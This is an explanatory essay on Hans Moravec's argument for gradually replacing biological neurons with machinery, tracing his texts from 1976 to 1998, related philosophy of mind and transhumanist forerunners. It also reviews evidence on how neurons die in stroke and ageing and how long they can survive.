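# Hans Moravec's argument for replacing fragile neurons with machinery

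## What is substrate replacement, and where did Moravec's proposal come from?

Substrate replacement means swapping the biological material of a brain for manufactured parts, with the aim of preserving the person's mind. Nobody has done this to a human being. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, did much to make the idea famous, writing about it at Stanford University in the 1970s and then at Carnegie Mellon University. He thought that the brain is delicate and wears out, and that a mind running on manufactured hardware would avoid both problems.

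Moravec was born in Austria in 1948 and grew up in Montreal. According to his online CV, *Hans P. Moravec*, he built his first robot at age ten from tin cans, batteries, lights and a motor. He went to Stanford in 1971 and received his doctorate there in 1980 for work on a camera-equipped robot that took about five hours to get through a cluttered obstacle course. From 1980 to 2005 he directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon, where he worked on how machines can map the space around them, and in 2003 he co-founded Seegrid, a maker of industrial mobile robots. He spent most of his career on robot navigation and wrote his essays on minds and brains alongside that work.

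The question about neurons predates all of that work. Charles Platt, a writer who profiled Moravec in the mid-1990s, tells the story in *Superhumanism*. Another student at Moravec's high school maintained that no machine could ever be truly human. Moravec replied by imagining a person whose neurons are replaced one at a time with man-made components that do the same job, and asked at what point the humanness would disappear. He started college in 1965, so the exchange happened by then. Platt wrote it down some thirty years later, presumably from Moravec's own memory, so the details may not be exact.

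At school, Moravec used the idea of replacing neurons with machinery in an argument about machines, but he later meant it as a plan. In *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), he acknowledged that readers might take his proposals for thought experiments, but said he saw them as "real, highly desirable, possibilities for the foreseeable future".

### Neurons, substrates and functionalism

The schoolboy argument works only if something else could do what a neuron does. A neuron is a cell that receives chemical signals from other neurons at junctions called synapses. When enough signals arrive close together, it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse down a long fibre called the axon. At the far end, the pulse releases chemicals onto the next cells. Learning alters these connections, so some neurons affect their neighbours more strongly and others less. A human brain contains roughly 86 billion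 neurons.

The retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, is a good example because scientists can describe what its cells do fairly exactly. Moravec described their jobs in *After Life* (1989). Some cells average the light over large patches of the image, and some over small patches. Others combine those averages with a short-term memory of their own to detect spots, lines and motion. About a million ganglion cells then send the results down the optic nerve about ten times a second. Programmers had already written software that finds spots and lines in television pictures, and Moravec estimated that such a program needs at least 100 computer instructions to produce one number like those a ganglion cell reports. If a small device matched a ganglion cell's output for every pattern of light, with the right timing, the rest of the brain would receive exactly the signals it received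 before.

The substrate is the physical material in which all this happens, such as neurons in a person or silicon circuits in a present-day computer. Few people would object to changing the substrate of a spot detector, but people disagree about replacing parts involved in pain, memory or the sense of being someone.

Functionalism is the view that all mental states depend on how the parts of a system interact, not on what they are made of. For a functionalist, pain is the state that injury causes and that makes a person wince, complain and want it to stop, so anything with a state that plays this role is in pain, whether it has nerve fibres or wires. Philosophers call one system a functional isomorph of another if their parts interact in the same pattern. A functionalist expects a functional isomorph of a brain to have the same mental life as that brain. Biological naturalists disagree because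 they hold that consciousness depends on properties of living tissue that a computer program need not have.

Substrate independence is the claim that the same mind could exist in different materials. Functionalism is the usual reason for believing it, but a functionalist could consistently think that, in practice, only living tissue can reproduce the interactions in a brain finely or fast enough, so minds could not move to other materials. Moravec stated a version of the claim in 1986. He took the mind to be "entirely the consequence of interacting matter", and argued that if people could copy it from one machine to another, it would have an identity apart from any particular machinery.

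Neither claim settles whether the patient is the same person after the operation, because two people could have minds that are exactly alike. For this, Moravec needed a further view he called pattern identity, which holds that a person is the pattern and process in the head and body, regardless of the matter that carries it.

### Replacing, copying and emulating

The several terms for moving a mind out of a brain are easy to confuse. Gradual replacement is substrate replacement in many small steps while the subject stays awake, or at least alive. Imagine a worm with exactly 1,000 neurons. Each day, an engineer replaces one neuron with an electronic part that responds to its neighbours as the old cell did, while the worm keeps crawling and feeding. After 500 days half of its neurons are electronic, and after 1,000 days all of them are, with only one worm existing at any point in the process.

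In scan-and-copy, a second engineer records all thousand of the worm's neurons and their connections at once, then starts up a copy in another building. At no stage is a worm part neuron and part machine, and afterwards there are two worms, unless the scan destroyed the first.

A whole brain emulation is a computer model detailed enough to reproduce the workings of a particular brain. The term describes a product, while the other two describe procedures. The second engineer makes an emulation if the copy is a program running on a computer. The first engineer doesn't, because a thousand separate electronic parts wired up in the old pattern are a rebuilt nervous system rather than a model of the worm. Moravec's idea changed on this point. At school he imagined replacement parts, but in his essays of the 1970s a robot surgeon replaces small clumps of neurons with a program in a computer beside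 the operating table, so the patient goes through a gradual replacement and ends up as an emulation.

Mind uploading is any process that is supposed to move or copy a person's mind from a brain to a computer. Moravec called it "transmigration" in the 1970s and 1980s and "downloading" in 1992, though most later writers use "downloading" for the opposite direction. A digital mind is any mind that runs as a computation, including one that programmers build from scratch.

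Robert Freitas saw early on why people would care which procedure was used. In *Xenology* (1979), a long study of what extraterrestrial life might be like, he considered schemes that read out the contents of a brain and imprint them on an artificial one. He wrote that the new being would talk and behave just like the old one, but the original self would be dead. He thought a slow transfer might avoid this, and gave two examples. One came from Jonathan Boswell, a physicist at the University of Virginia, who had suggested using electrodes to link an ageing brain to a machine over many years. The patient would first see through the machine's cameras, later hear through it, and eventually share the thinking with it. The other was Moravec's surgeon, which Freitas quoted at length. Moravec worried much less about copies. In 1986 he offered the instant scan as a convenience for patients too squeamish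 for surgery, and called a faithful copy exactly as good as the original.

### Moravec's texts in order

Moravec returned to the proposal for more than twenty years, often reusing whole paragraphs. These are the main texts, with dates checked against the originals and his CV.

- 1976, revised 1978. Moravec's *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976) contains the surgeon scene and his complaint about protein as a building material. The science fiction magazine *Analog* printed an essay under this title in February 1979.
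- 1978. Moravec's *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine* (1978) repeats the scene almost word for word under the heading "Transmigration". The copyright line has 1978, but the essay reached print only in January 1982, in an anthology that Jerry Pournelle edited.
- 1986. *Dualism Through Reductionism* goes back to a symposium on AI and the human mind at Yale in March 1986. It adds the instant copy and the discussion of identity. The CV has the title as "Dualism from Reductionism".
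- October 1988. *Mind Children: The Future of Robot and Human Intelligence*, from Harvard University Press, brought the idea to a general audience. Moravec adapted *After Life* from it the next year.
- 1992. Moravec's *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992) describes electronics taking over from a brain as it begins to fail.
- November 1998. Oxford University Press published *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind*. Many references date the book to 1999.

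The date of the first entry is uncertain. The surviving text is dated July 21, 1976 and then "this version 1978", and it mentions a chess tournament of March 1977, so Moravec rewrote at least part of it after 1976. He described his September 1977 essay, *Intelligent Machines* (1977), as an amalgam of "Todays Computers" and an older piece on computing power, so some version of "Todays Computers" existed by then. It is safe to say that Moravec had written the surgeon scene by 1978, but it may not have been in the 1976 version.

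Moravec's reasons for wanting the operation changed more than the operation itself. In the 1970s he offered it to "the egomaniacs among us", people who would not accept being left behind by machines that improve far faster than biology can. He brought up protein mainly to explain why genetic engineering would not be enough. In 1992 he started from decay, arguing that the brain is a biological machine "not designed to function forever", even in ideal surroundings. In this version, the owner replaces the grey matter piece by piece as it gives out.

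### Forerunners and transhumanism

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to overcome the limits of human biology, such as ageing and death. The biologist Julian Huxley is usually credited with coining the word. In *A History of Transhumanist Thought* (2005), the philosopher Nick Bostrom quotes Huxley's definition, "man remaining man, but transcending himself", and dates it to 1927. That date is doubtful, because scholars disagree about who coined the term and are unsure when Huxley first used it, according to the website Critical Posthumanism. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of transhumanism* traces the term to a 1940 paper by W. D. Lighthall.

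The ambition is older than the word "transhumanism". Some historians call the Russian thinker Nikolai Fedorov the first transhumanist, and H. G. Wells is often counted as a forerunner. In 1923 the biochemist J. B. S. Haldane published *Daedalus*, a bestselling essay in which he looked forward to a society that would use genetics to make people taller, healthier and cleverer. Bostrom credits it with setting off a run of books about the future, one of which came much closer to Moravec's proposal than the rest.

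In *The World, the Flesh & the Devil* (1929), J. D. Bernal, a crystallographer working in Britain, considered Haldane's genetic route and found it slow and ultimately limited by what flesh and blood can do. He preferred surgery and machinery. His transformed human would live an ordinary bodily life of 60 to 120 years, for dancing, poetry and love, and then have an operation to leave the body behind. The brain would go into a short, rigid cylinder filled with fluid, where an artificial heart, lung and digestive system would feed it, and its nerves would connect to instruments and mechanical limbs. Bernal guessed that brain cells might last three hundred or perhaps a thousand years in such conditions. He asked readers to take all this "rather as a fable".

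Towards the end of the chapter, Bernal went further and predicted that manufactured material would gradually take over functions such as memory and reflexes, and that workers of the future could repair the brain part by part. Even replacing a living brain cell with "a synthetic apparatus", he wrote, "would not destroy the continuity of consciousness". This is the central claim of gradual replacement, which Bernal stated without argument almost fifty years before Moravec's essays.

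Bernal also wrote before electronic computers existed, which accounts for most of the difference between his proposal and Moravec's. Bernal's synthetic cells are replacement parts for a brain that remains a single object, which an accident can destroy. Once Moravec's surgeon has turned the brain into a program, its owner can copy it, store it, speed it up or send it by laser. In 1978 Moravec did consider something very like Bernal's cylinder, the transplant of a human brain into a manufactured body. He saw some merit in it because the new body could suit its surroundings, but objected that the brain would be no cleverer than before.

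The earliest influences Moravec described came from fiction. When Dike Blair asked him about science fiction in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, he recalled reading Arthur C. Clarke and A. E. van Vogt at about ten, and identifying with the giant thinking computer in van Vogt's *The World of Null-A*. His contact with organised transhumanism came later. The magazine *Extropy* printed *Pigs in Cyberspace* in January 1993, and in April 1994 he gave the keynote speech at the first conference on transhumanist thought, held by the Extropy Institute in Sunnyvale, California. In 1998, at Bostrom's invitation, he published an estimate of when computers would match the brain in the first volume of the *Journal of Transhumanism*.

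Moravec never fit Huxley's definition comfortably, because Huxley wanted man to remain man. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec expected that people who had moved into machines would strip out their simulated bodies and then their old ways of thinking to compete with artificial minds, and that the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human".

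## What did Moravec say was wrong with biological brains?

Moravec thought that protein was a poor building material for life in space and that brains wear out with age even in comfortable surroundings. He made these two complaints about durability in different essays and for different purposes, and neither was his main reason for wanting to leave biology. It bothered him more that human intelligence is slow and fixed while machines keep improving.

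### Protein as a building material

In *Today's Computers*, his essay of 1976 to 1978, Moravec called being made of protein "a major drawback". He wrote that protein is stable only in a narrow range of temperatures and pressures, that high-energy disturbances damage it, and that it rules out many components and ways of building. Proteins are long chain molecules that cells assemble on instructions from DNA. They carry out many of the body's functions, and most have to fold into a particular shape before they work. Heat undoes the folding, which is why egg white sets in a hot pan.

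Moravec's point about components is mainly about how they can be made, rather than how fragile they are. Cells build in water, at about body temperature, and can make only what DNA can specify. Chip makers heat silicon to around a thousand degrees Celsius to make transistors, so an embryo could not grow one the same way. A designer who had to work in protein could not use such parts, no matter how durable the protein was.

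Moravec's complaint was aimed at genetic engineering as a way for people to keep up with machines. Designers could use mathematics and computer simulation to plan cleverer generations of human beings, as engineers do for aircraft, but he said this was just like building robots out of protein instead of metal and plastic.

In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec began the same complaint with the words "Away from Earth", which suit an essay largely about who will settle the solar system. The version without those words is probably older, because he kept them when he reused the passage in 1989. He pointed out that small space probes work unprotected through vacuum, radiation and extreme temperatures, while people in space need massive machinery to imitate conditions on Earth. By his figures, the Apollo project spent forty billion dollars putting people on the moon, and Viking landed machines on Mars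 for one billion.

Moravec's complaint about protein is much weaker on Earth. The body keeps the brain at about 37 degrees, the pressure outside hardly varies, and the atmosphere stops most of the radiation from space. Protein works well under those conditions. Blows to the head, strokes and lack of oxygen do harm people's brains on Earth, but Moravec mentioned none of these in his complaint.

The fullest version of Moravec's argument is in *After Life*, a 1989 article he adapted from *Mind Children*. There he concluded that a genetically engineered superhuman would be "just a second-rate kind of robot". He expected ordinary engineering and biotechnology to merge into one set of techniques covering every material. Robot builders would then choose whatever suited each part, "including, where appropriate, living biological materials". He called the superhuman second-rate because it could be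 built only through DNA-guided protein synthesis, not because he objected to protein as one material among many.

Moravec also objected to genetic engineering because the improved people would be somebody else, an objection that would apply even if protein were indestructible. In 1978 he wrote that second-rate superhumans are just as threatening as first-rate ones, whatever they are made of. In 1989 he asked whether "you and I, personally" could share in the robots' future, and redesigning later generations would not help people who are already alive.

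*After Life* is an adaptation of the book, but quotations in two reviews suggest that its wording differs very little. Rasmus, in a short review also titled *Mind Children*, reprints the book's paragraph on transplanting a brain into a robot body, and the mathematician Roger Penrose quoted a long extract from the surgery scene in *The New York Review of Books* in February 1990. Both passages match the article almost word for word. Neither reviewer quoted the protein passage, but it very probably follows the book as closely, since it comes just before the transplant paragraph in the article.

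### Slow neurons

*After Life* also criticizes neurons for being slow, an objection missing from the 1970s passages about protein. Moravec wrote that neurons can switch less than a thousand times a second, while the computer components of the day switched billions of times a second. He thought it unlikely that anyone would ever close this gap of at least a million to one by improving neurons.

This comparison is between single parts, and a brain has tens of billions of them working at once. In *The Endless Frontier*, Moravec assumed 40 billion neurons, each able to change state 1,000 times a second. Counting each possible change as one bit gives

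40 × 10⁹ × 10³ = 4 × 10¹³ bits per second.

Moravec rated the PDP-10, a computer that many AI researchers used, at about 10⁷ bits per second. He estimated that the brain was roughly a million times more powerful, although its parts were far slower.

In 1989 he reached a similar result from the retina. A computer would need about a billion instructions per second to do the retina's work. The whole brain has 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume, so he multiplied by 10,000 as a compromise and got 10 trillion instructions per second. That was 10,000 times the power of the Cray 2, one of the fastest supercomputers then on sale.

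By Moravec's own numbers, slow neurons limited how much the brain could improve, though they did not make it a poor computer. In all his versions of the surgery before 1992, the patient ends up as a program with a speed control, turns it from "slow" to "fast", and thinks a thousand times faster. On the 1989 estimate, this would take a machine that executes 10¹⁶ instructions per second. Moravec also estimated that the cost of computing fell a thousandfold every twenty years. If that continued, a person who could just afford to run at normal speed could afford the faster setting twenty years later, while biological neurons would still fire at the same rate.

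He also thought minds could move beyond silicon. He suggested that a traveller could visit a neutron star, the extremely dense remnant of a collapsed star, by sending their mind to a robot built there from the star's own matter. Nuclear reactions are about a million times faster than chemical ones, so he guessed that the traveller might think a million times faster.

### Brains that wear out

The ageing argument is clearest in *Pigs in Cyberspace*. Moravec imagined people who spend more and more time operating distant robots or living in simulations. As their bodies weaken, they connect their nerves directly to the electronics and discard their muscles and sense organs, until each of them is a brain on life support. Then the brain begins to fail too, which he thought would happen "even in an optimal physical environment".

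That condition separates the argument from the one about protein, which depends on surroundings that are bad for protein. The remedies also differ. Tougher material would help an astronaut, but an ageing brain needs maintenance, because machines made of tough materials wear out too. Moravec expected the replacement electronics to "work at least as well" as the old grey matter and to make the person's thoughts clearer.

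Moravec had already used the idea in 1986, in *Dualism Through Reductionism*. He suggested cutting the corpus callosum, the bundle of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and connecting a computer across the gap. The computer would monitor the signals between the halves, learn to imitate both and start adding messages of its own. Eventually it would take over lost functions "as your original brain fades away from natural causes". The essay also describes Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, in which an old woman with advanced senility writes programs to replace her abilities as they disappear, hoping to finish before she dies.

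The 1986 proposal deals with a problem that the 1992 version leaves open. If the owner waits until a piece of brain malfunctions, the replacement has to do what that piece did when it was healthy, and some of that information may already be gone. A computer that had monitored the brain for years could have learned it before it was lost. Moravec did not discuss this difference in 1992. Brains do deteriorate, as he claimed, but his remedy depends heavily on when the replacement starts.

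Moravec also complained in *Mind Children* that "too many hard-earned aspects of our mental existence simply die with us". A person's genes usually survive in children and other relatives, and he thought that trying out new combinations this way was probably to the genes' evolutionary advantage, but what the person has learned is not passed on in the same way. He was blunter in a 1995 interview with Platt, saying that scientists live just long enough to begin figuring things out before their brains start to deteriorate and they die.

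### Toughness, repair and copying

Moravec credited machinery with three advantages in durability: its material can be tougher, its parts can be replaced, and its information can be copied. He often moved from one to another without saying so, but an object can have one without the others. A granite block lasts because granite is hard. A wooden ship can outlast all its original planks if shipwrights keep replacing the rotten ones. A novel can survive on cheap paper because people reprint it.

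In minds, too, tough material, replaceable parts and the ability to be copied are separate properties. If doctors could grow fresh neurons to replace dying ones, the brain would have replaceable parts, but its material would be no tougher and nobody would be able to copy the patient's mind. A sealed electronic brain might withstand radiation that would kill a person, yet be impossible to repair or read. An emulation on flimsy hardware would be easy to destroy, but its owner could restart it from a recording.

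Moravec's protein passages are about toughness, and his 1992 argument about ageing is about repair. Immediately after that argument, he described the repaired person as "a pattern impressed on electronic hardware" and suggested moving the pattern between machines as people copy programs between processors. This would require a way to read the state of every part of the brain, as well as replacing every part with electronics. He had been more careful in *Today's Computers*, where the machine has a port through which the program can be read out and changed, and he attributed the major possibilities to that port.

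Copying also provides much of the protection that a reader might expect from tough hardware. Moravec assumed that an accident could destroy the machine a person was living in, and relied on a backup copy for that case.

### The argument in numbered steps

Moravec never numbered his premises. His case for replacement on grounds of durability comes to this:

1. A biological brain works only within narrow limits of temperature, pressure and radiation. (Factual.)
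2. It wears out with age, even in ideal surroundings. (Factual.)
3. Manufactured hardware can withstand harsher conditions, people can replace its parts, and they can copy the information in it. (Factual.)
4. Engineers will be able to build hardware that does what a particular person's neurons do, accurately enough to take over from them. (Factual, and a prediction.)
5. Such hardware would have the same mental life as the brain it replaced, including consciousness. (Philosophical.)
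6. Pattern identity is correct, so a person survives as long as their pattern continues. (Philosophical.)
7. Continuing in this form would be better for the person than staying biological, even allowing for the risks. (Philosophical, because it is a judgement of value, though the size of the risks is a matter of fact.)

Conclusion: once the operation is available, a person who wants to go on living has good reason to have it.

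Someone who plans to stay on Earth doesn't need premise 1, since ageing is enough to make a replacement attractive. Premise 3 contains three separate claims, and the argument doesn't need all of them. For instance, repair alone might be enough against ageing, while surviving the sudden destruction of the whole machine requires a copy. Premises 4 to 7 are harder to drop, because durable hardware would be no use to the patient if it had no consciousness or housed a different person.

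Moravec spent most of his pages on the prediction in premise 4, particularly how much computing power a brain's work requires and when people will be able to buy it. He defended premise 6 at length in 1986, but he mostly took premise 5 for granted. Penrose objected to this in *The New York Review of Books*, calling it a great pity that Moravec had not even indicated that his view of minds as computations was controversial.

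The same philosophical premises support a different argument, which Moravec cared about more. It replaces premises 1 and 2 with the claim that a biological brain's intelligence is limited and fixed while machines keep improving. Premise 3 becomes the claim that people can speed up and extend a mind that runs as a program. This argument would be unaffected if neurons turned out to be far tougher than he supposed.

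### What Moravec wanted most

The order in which he gave his reasons is fairly consistent.

| Text | The reason that comes first | Where fragility or ageing comes in |
|---|---|---|
| *Today's Computers*, 1976–78 | Machines evolve so fast that biology "seems to stand still" | Protein is a drawback of genetic engineering |
| *The Endless Frontier*, 1978 | People do not like "being upstaged by our creations" | Protein again, but only away from Earth |
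| *Dualism Through Reductionism*, 1986 | Machines will overtake people "in every area" | No complaint about protein; a computer takes over from a fading brain |
| *After Life*, 1989 | A long life loses much of its point if machines leave people behind | Protein, followed by the slowness of neurons |
| *Pigs in Cyberspace*, 1992 | Biological humans are ill-equipped to explore and settle the universe | Wearing out is the reason for replacing the brain |
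| Platt's interview, 1995 | Human mental capacity is "extremely limited" | Deterioration and death come next |

Across these texts, keeping up with machines ranks first among Moravec's reasons for replacing the brain, closely followed by thinking faster or better. Escaping age and death is third, and the weakness of protein is last. The exception is *Pigs in Cyberspace*, where a failing brain is the only reason he gave for starting the replacement, though he soon returned to competition. He expected a human mind in a world of artificial ones to be like a person in a deep-sea diving suit plodding among acrobatic dolphins.

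Two passages in *After Life* strongly support the ranking. Moravec began his discussion of leaving the brain by saying that some people, himself included, expected methods of extending human life to be found within their lifetimes and looked forward to "a few eons of exploring the universe". The thought of spending that time listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby-talk disappointed him. So he expected to get a long life by other means, and wanted the operation to make that life worth having.

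In the other passage, Moravec returned to his 1978 objection to brain transplants. The only problem he named was "our biggest handicap, the limited and fixed intelligence of the human brain". He did not mention fragility, although a brain in a robot body would still be made of protein and would still age.

Moravec's own research helps explain why he cared so much about improvement. In the preface to his 1998 book, posted online as *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*, he recalled working on robot vision at Stanford in 1978. Each picture had a million points, and his computer needed seconds just to touch every point and hours to match the views from two eyes. Human vision did vastly more every tenth of a second. He was working with machines that were much worse than brains, but he was impressed by how quickly they were improving. In *The Endless Frontier*, he called their rate of progress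 their "major advantage" and estimated that they were advancing as far in decades as biological evolution had in 100 million years.

In 1989, Moravec would have wanted to replace a brain's neurons with machinery even if doctors could keep the brain healthy for a million years, because a healthy brain would still fall behind. He did not expect the operation to preserve people as they were. Towards the end of *Dualism Through Reductionism*, he argued that "an immortal cannot hope to survive unchanged", since competitors keep raising the standard that any survivor has to meet. He recommended embracing the change, and accepted that people would then lose their present character faster.

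## How easily are neurons damaged, and how well do brains cope?

Neurons start to die within minutes of losing their blood supply, but most last a person's whole life if the supply continues. So Moravec's first two premises, that a brain works only within narrow limits and that it wears out even in ideal surroundings, need separate tests.

### Cells that have to last a lifetime

Most tissues renew themselves. Yong (2013) writes in *Neurons Could Outlive the Bodies That Contain Them* that the cells on the surface of the skin are about two weeks old and the oldest red blood cells about four months. Most neurons, however, are as old as the person they belong to. They stop dividing before birth, and according to the review *Polymerases and DNA Repair in Neurons*, they cannot start again, even in response to signals that make other resting cells divide.

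The likely reason is that the connections between neurons hold what a person has learned, and a new cell could not easily join a working circuit without some loss of that information, according to *Axonal mRNA translation in neurological disorders*. Freitas quoted an older version of this worry from the writer Osborn Segerberg, who feared that a being with self-renewing brain cells "would forever be turning into someone else". Freitas replied that people supposedly lose 100,000 neurons a day without noticing any change in personality, so gaining 100,000 a day might do no more harm.

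The hippocampus, a region needed for forming new memories, may be an exception. Spalding and colleagues measured carbon-14 in the DNA of hippocampal neurons from people aged 19 to 92. Nuclear weapons tests had raised the level of carbon-14 in the air, and a neuron keeps the DNA it was born with, so its carbon-14 level shows roughly when it formed. They estimated that adults gain about 700 hippocampal neurons a day, a result summarised in *Humanised Environmental Enrichment*. The 2025 review *Brain structural plasticity in large-brained mammals* argues instead that production in the human hippocampus largely ends by adolescence. The disagreement hardly affects Moravec's premise, because even 700 neurons a day for sixty years would add only about 15 million to a brain of 86 billion.

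### Minutes without blood

The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, according to *Energy Metabolism Decline in the Aging Brain*. A neuron can fire only because it keeps different concentrations of sodium and potassium on the two sides of its membrane. Pumps maintain the difference, and they run on ATP, the molecule that carries energy inside cells. The brain makes nearly all its ATP from glucose and oxygen and stores very little of either. Its reserves can support neurons for only one to three minutes, according to *Glucose and the Injured Brain-Monitored in the Neurointensive Care Unit*.

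Most strokes happen when something blocks an artery in the brain. In the worst-affected tissue, ATP production falls severely within five minutes, according to the review *Comprehensive Management of Stroke*. The cells' ion pumps then fail, potassium leaks out and calcium floods in, which sets off reactions that destroy the cells.

In *Time is brain* (2006), the neurologist Jeffrey Saver estimated how fast a stroke kills neurons. He used estimates from earlier studies that a large blocked artery typically destroys 54 millilitres of brain over 10 hours, and that the human forebrain has 22 billion neurons. Fifty-four millilitres is about a twentieth of the forebrain, so the stroke kills a little over 1.1 billion neurons, or 1.9 million a minute. It also destroys 14 billion synapses a minute.

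This is an average, and few patients are close to it. Desai, Rocha and colleagues (2019), in *High Variability in Neuronal Loss*, applied the same method to scans of 415 patients with blocked large arteries. Their mean was almost the same, at 2 million neurons a minute, but the median was 0.9 million. The slowest losses were below 35,000 a minute and the fastest above 27 million. The rate depends heavily on whether neighbouring arteries can supply the area served by the blocked artery, one of the factors listed in *Tissue clock-guided prediction and intervention of futile recanalization*.

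The dying core is usually surrounded by a zone that still gets some blood. Neurons there stop firing but stay alive for a time, and the tissue can recover fully, according to *Brain Energy Metabolism in Ischemic Stroke*. Doctors who reopen the artery are mainly trying to save this zone.

### Counting neurons in old brains

When Moravec began writing about brains, the usual belief was that they lose neurons steadily throughout adult life. Freitas reported that Harold Brody, of the State University of New York at Buffalo, calculated a loss of about 100,000 neurons a day and concluded that the whole brain would decay away in 250 to 350 years. Freitas assumed that a brain starts with ten billion neurons, which would last 274 years at that rate.

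Early researchers counted the neurons they could see in thin slices of tissue. A large cell extends through more slices than a small one, so if neurons shrink with age, an old brain will seem to have fewer. Tissue can also shrink during preparation, which changes how densely the cells are packed even if none are missing. *Regional and Gender Study of Neuronal Density in Brain during Aging* reports that counts from the 1950s onwards put the loss at between 10% and 60%, depending on the method and the type of neuron.

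Newer methods, called unbiased stereology, avoid most of this. The researcher samples small volumes throughout a region, counts each cell only once whatever its size, and scales up to a total. Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, did this for the neocortex of 94 Danish brains. The neocortex is the folded outer sheet that handles much of perception, language and planning. It had 19 billion neurons on average in women and 23 billion in men, and lost about 10% of them between the ages of 20 and 90.

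Brody's rate of daily loss was nearly right for the neocortex, but it has many more neurons than people had thought. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers in the human cerebral and cerebellar cortex* (Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius, 2014) gives a loss of about 85,000 neurons a day, or 9.5% between the ages of 18 and 93. At that rate, 21 billion neurons would last almost 700 years.

Even the 10% figure may be too high. Nobody can count the neurons in one person's brain at 20 and again at 90, so researchers compare different people. Peters (1998) noted that the older people grew up with worse food and health care. If their brains were smaller from the start, part of the apparent loss never happened. Pakkenberg and Gundersen found that body size had no effect on neuron numbers, which weakens that explanation but doesn't rule it out. According to the 2024 review *The uniqueness of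 the human brain*, they also didn't examine the tissue for disease, so some of the older brains may have been in the early stages of dementia.

Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023), in *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, dealt with that problem by accepting only brains from people with no history of cognitive decline and no sign of disease under the microscope. They dissolved the tissue of 43 people aged 25 to 87 into a uniform suspension and counted the cell nuclei. The number of cortical neurons did not fall with age. The average was 10.2 billion, about half the Danish figure. The count left out one part of the temporal lobe, but that part is far too small to explain the gap, so the two methods still give very different totals. On either count, a healthy old person keeps at least nine-tenths of their cortical neurons.

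Saver's best-known comparison is that an untreated stroke ages the brain by 3.6 years every hour. His calculation assumes that normal ageing kills about 33 million neurons a year. If healthy ageing kills hardly any, the comparison is meaningless, though the stroke is just as destructive.

### What does wear out

The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, loses neurons unevenly. Its total number of neurons barely changes with age, but Walløe and colleagues report that the front part, which helps to control posture and walking, loses about 40% of its two main types of neuron. In *Cerebellar Purkinje cell stripe patterns reveal a differential vulnerability and resistance*, Donofrio and colleagues found that, in ageing mice, Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry signals out of the cerebellar cortex, often die in stripes with healthy bands between them. Some mice lost none. At about 14 months,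 one mouse had striped losses while his brother from the same litter had none, so age alone does not determine which cells die.

The brain's wiring declines more consistently than its number of cells. White matter consists mostly of axons wrapped in myelin, a fatty coating that speeds up their signals. Over adult life, it loses 28% of its volume in the cerebral hemispheres and 26% in the cerebellum, according to Walløe and colleagues, and the number of cells that make myelin in the neocortex falls by 27%. A young neocortex has 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres of myelinated fibre, and the length drops sharply with age, according to *Aging and the human neocortex*. Many neurons also lose branches and synapses, although in at least one area of the mouse cortex the density of synaptic contacts stays steady into old age.

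Neurons repair themselves by breaking down worn proteins and building new ones, so most of the protein in a neuron is far younger than the neuron. In this respect a brain is already like a wooden ship whose crew keeps replacing the planks. Mature neurons also resist many of the stresses that make other cells self-destruct, according to the 2018 review *Neuronal Cell Death Mechanisms in Major Neurodegenerative Diseases*.

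DNA is harder to maintain because a neuron has to repair its original copy for life. By-products of the cell's heavy use of oxygen constantly damage it, and repair becomes less reliable with age. Aging neurons also get less efficient at disposing of damaged protein. Because a neuron doesn't divide, it can't share this waste between two daughter cells and has to keep what it can't break down. Old neurons often contain lipofuscin, an insoluble pigment left over from incomplete digestion. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues note that 20% to 30% of healthy older adults also have deposits of amyloid, the protein that forms plaques in Alzheimer's disease.

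In healthy people, mental speed and working memory can start to decline after about age 30, and memory for events at around 70, while vocabulary usually keeps growing. Moravec remarks that scientists' brains start to deteriorate just as the scientists begin figuring things out. This is fair for speed, but much less so for knowledge.

### Mouse neurons in rats

Magrassi, Leto and Rossi (2013), in *Lifespan of neurons is uncoupled from organismal lifespan*, tested whether neurons wear out by themselves or because the body around them does. They took cells from the developing cerebellum of mouse embryos and injected about 50,000 into the same region of each fetus of a longer-lived animal, the rat. The mouse cells made a green fluorescent protein, so the researchers could recognise them years later. Sixty-nine rats were born alive, and the team let 59 live until they were within about two days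 of death, according to Dambrot (2013), in *Separate lives*. The grafts survived in around a third of the rats.

The donor mice lived for 18 months on average and 26 at most. The mouse neurons transplanted into rats were still alive when the rats died, after as long as 36 months. The paper calls this double the donors' average lifespan. Yong makes a fairer comparison, between the longest neuron survival and the longest mouse life, and gets an increase of 38%. The researchers focused on Purkinje cells, a demanding test because mice normally lose almost half of theirs well before old age while rats keep nearly all, according to Medical Xpress' *No genetic clock for neuron longevity* (2013).

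So these neurons were not programmed to die at the end of a mouse's lifespan. Magrassi told Yong that neurons "may survive forever", but the experiment cannot show this because every graft died with its host. He also suggested to Dambrot that human neurons could last 160 years if nothing specific damaged them, but he got that number by doubling an average human lifespan of 80 years, by analogy with the rodents. Judith Campisi, who studied ageing at the Buck Institute in California, was not surprised by the result, since most people die with most of their neurons intact.

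It is uncertain why the mouse neurons lived longer. Diana Woodruff-Pak, a neuroscientist at Temple University, suspected that the rats' glia, the support cells of the brain, had kept them alive. Gilbert Bernier, a molecular biologist at the University of Montreal, suggested that something else in a mouse's brain, such as inflammation, may normally kill its Purkinje cells. On either explanation, how long a neuron lives depends heavily on its surroundings.

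However, the transplanted cells gradually lost spines, the tiny outgrowths where many synapses form, as they aged. They did so at the slower pace typical of rats, but ended up with about as few spines as neurons in an old mouse. This loss matters more to Moravec than the cells' survival, because if a person is a pattern, and much of that pattern lies in synapses, a neuron can live for centuries and still lose the part of the person it carried.

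### How brains cope with losses

A large stroke kills about a twentieth of the forebrain's neurons in ten hours and can leave a person unable to speak. Healthy ageing may remove a tenth of the neocortex's neurons over seventy years without causing any such disability. The stroke destroys whole circuits in one place, while ageing thins them out slowly, which gives the brain time to adjust.

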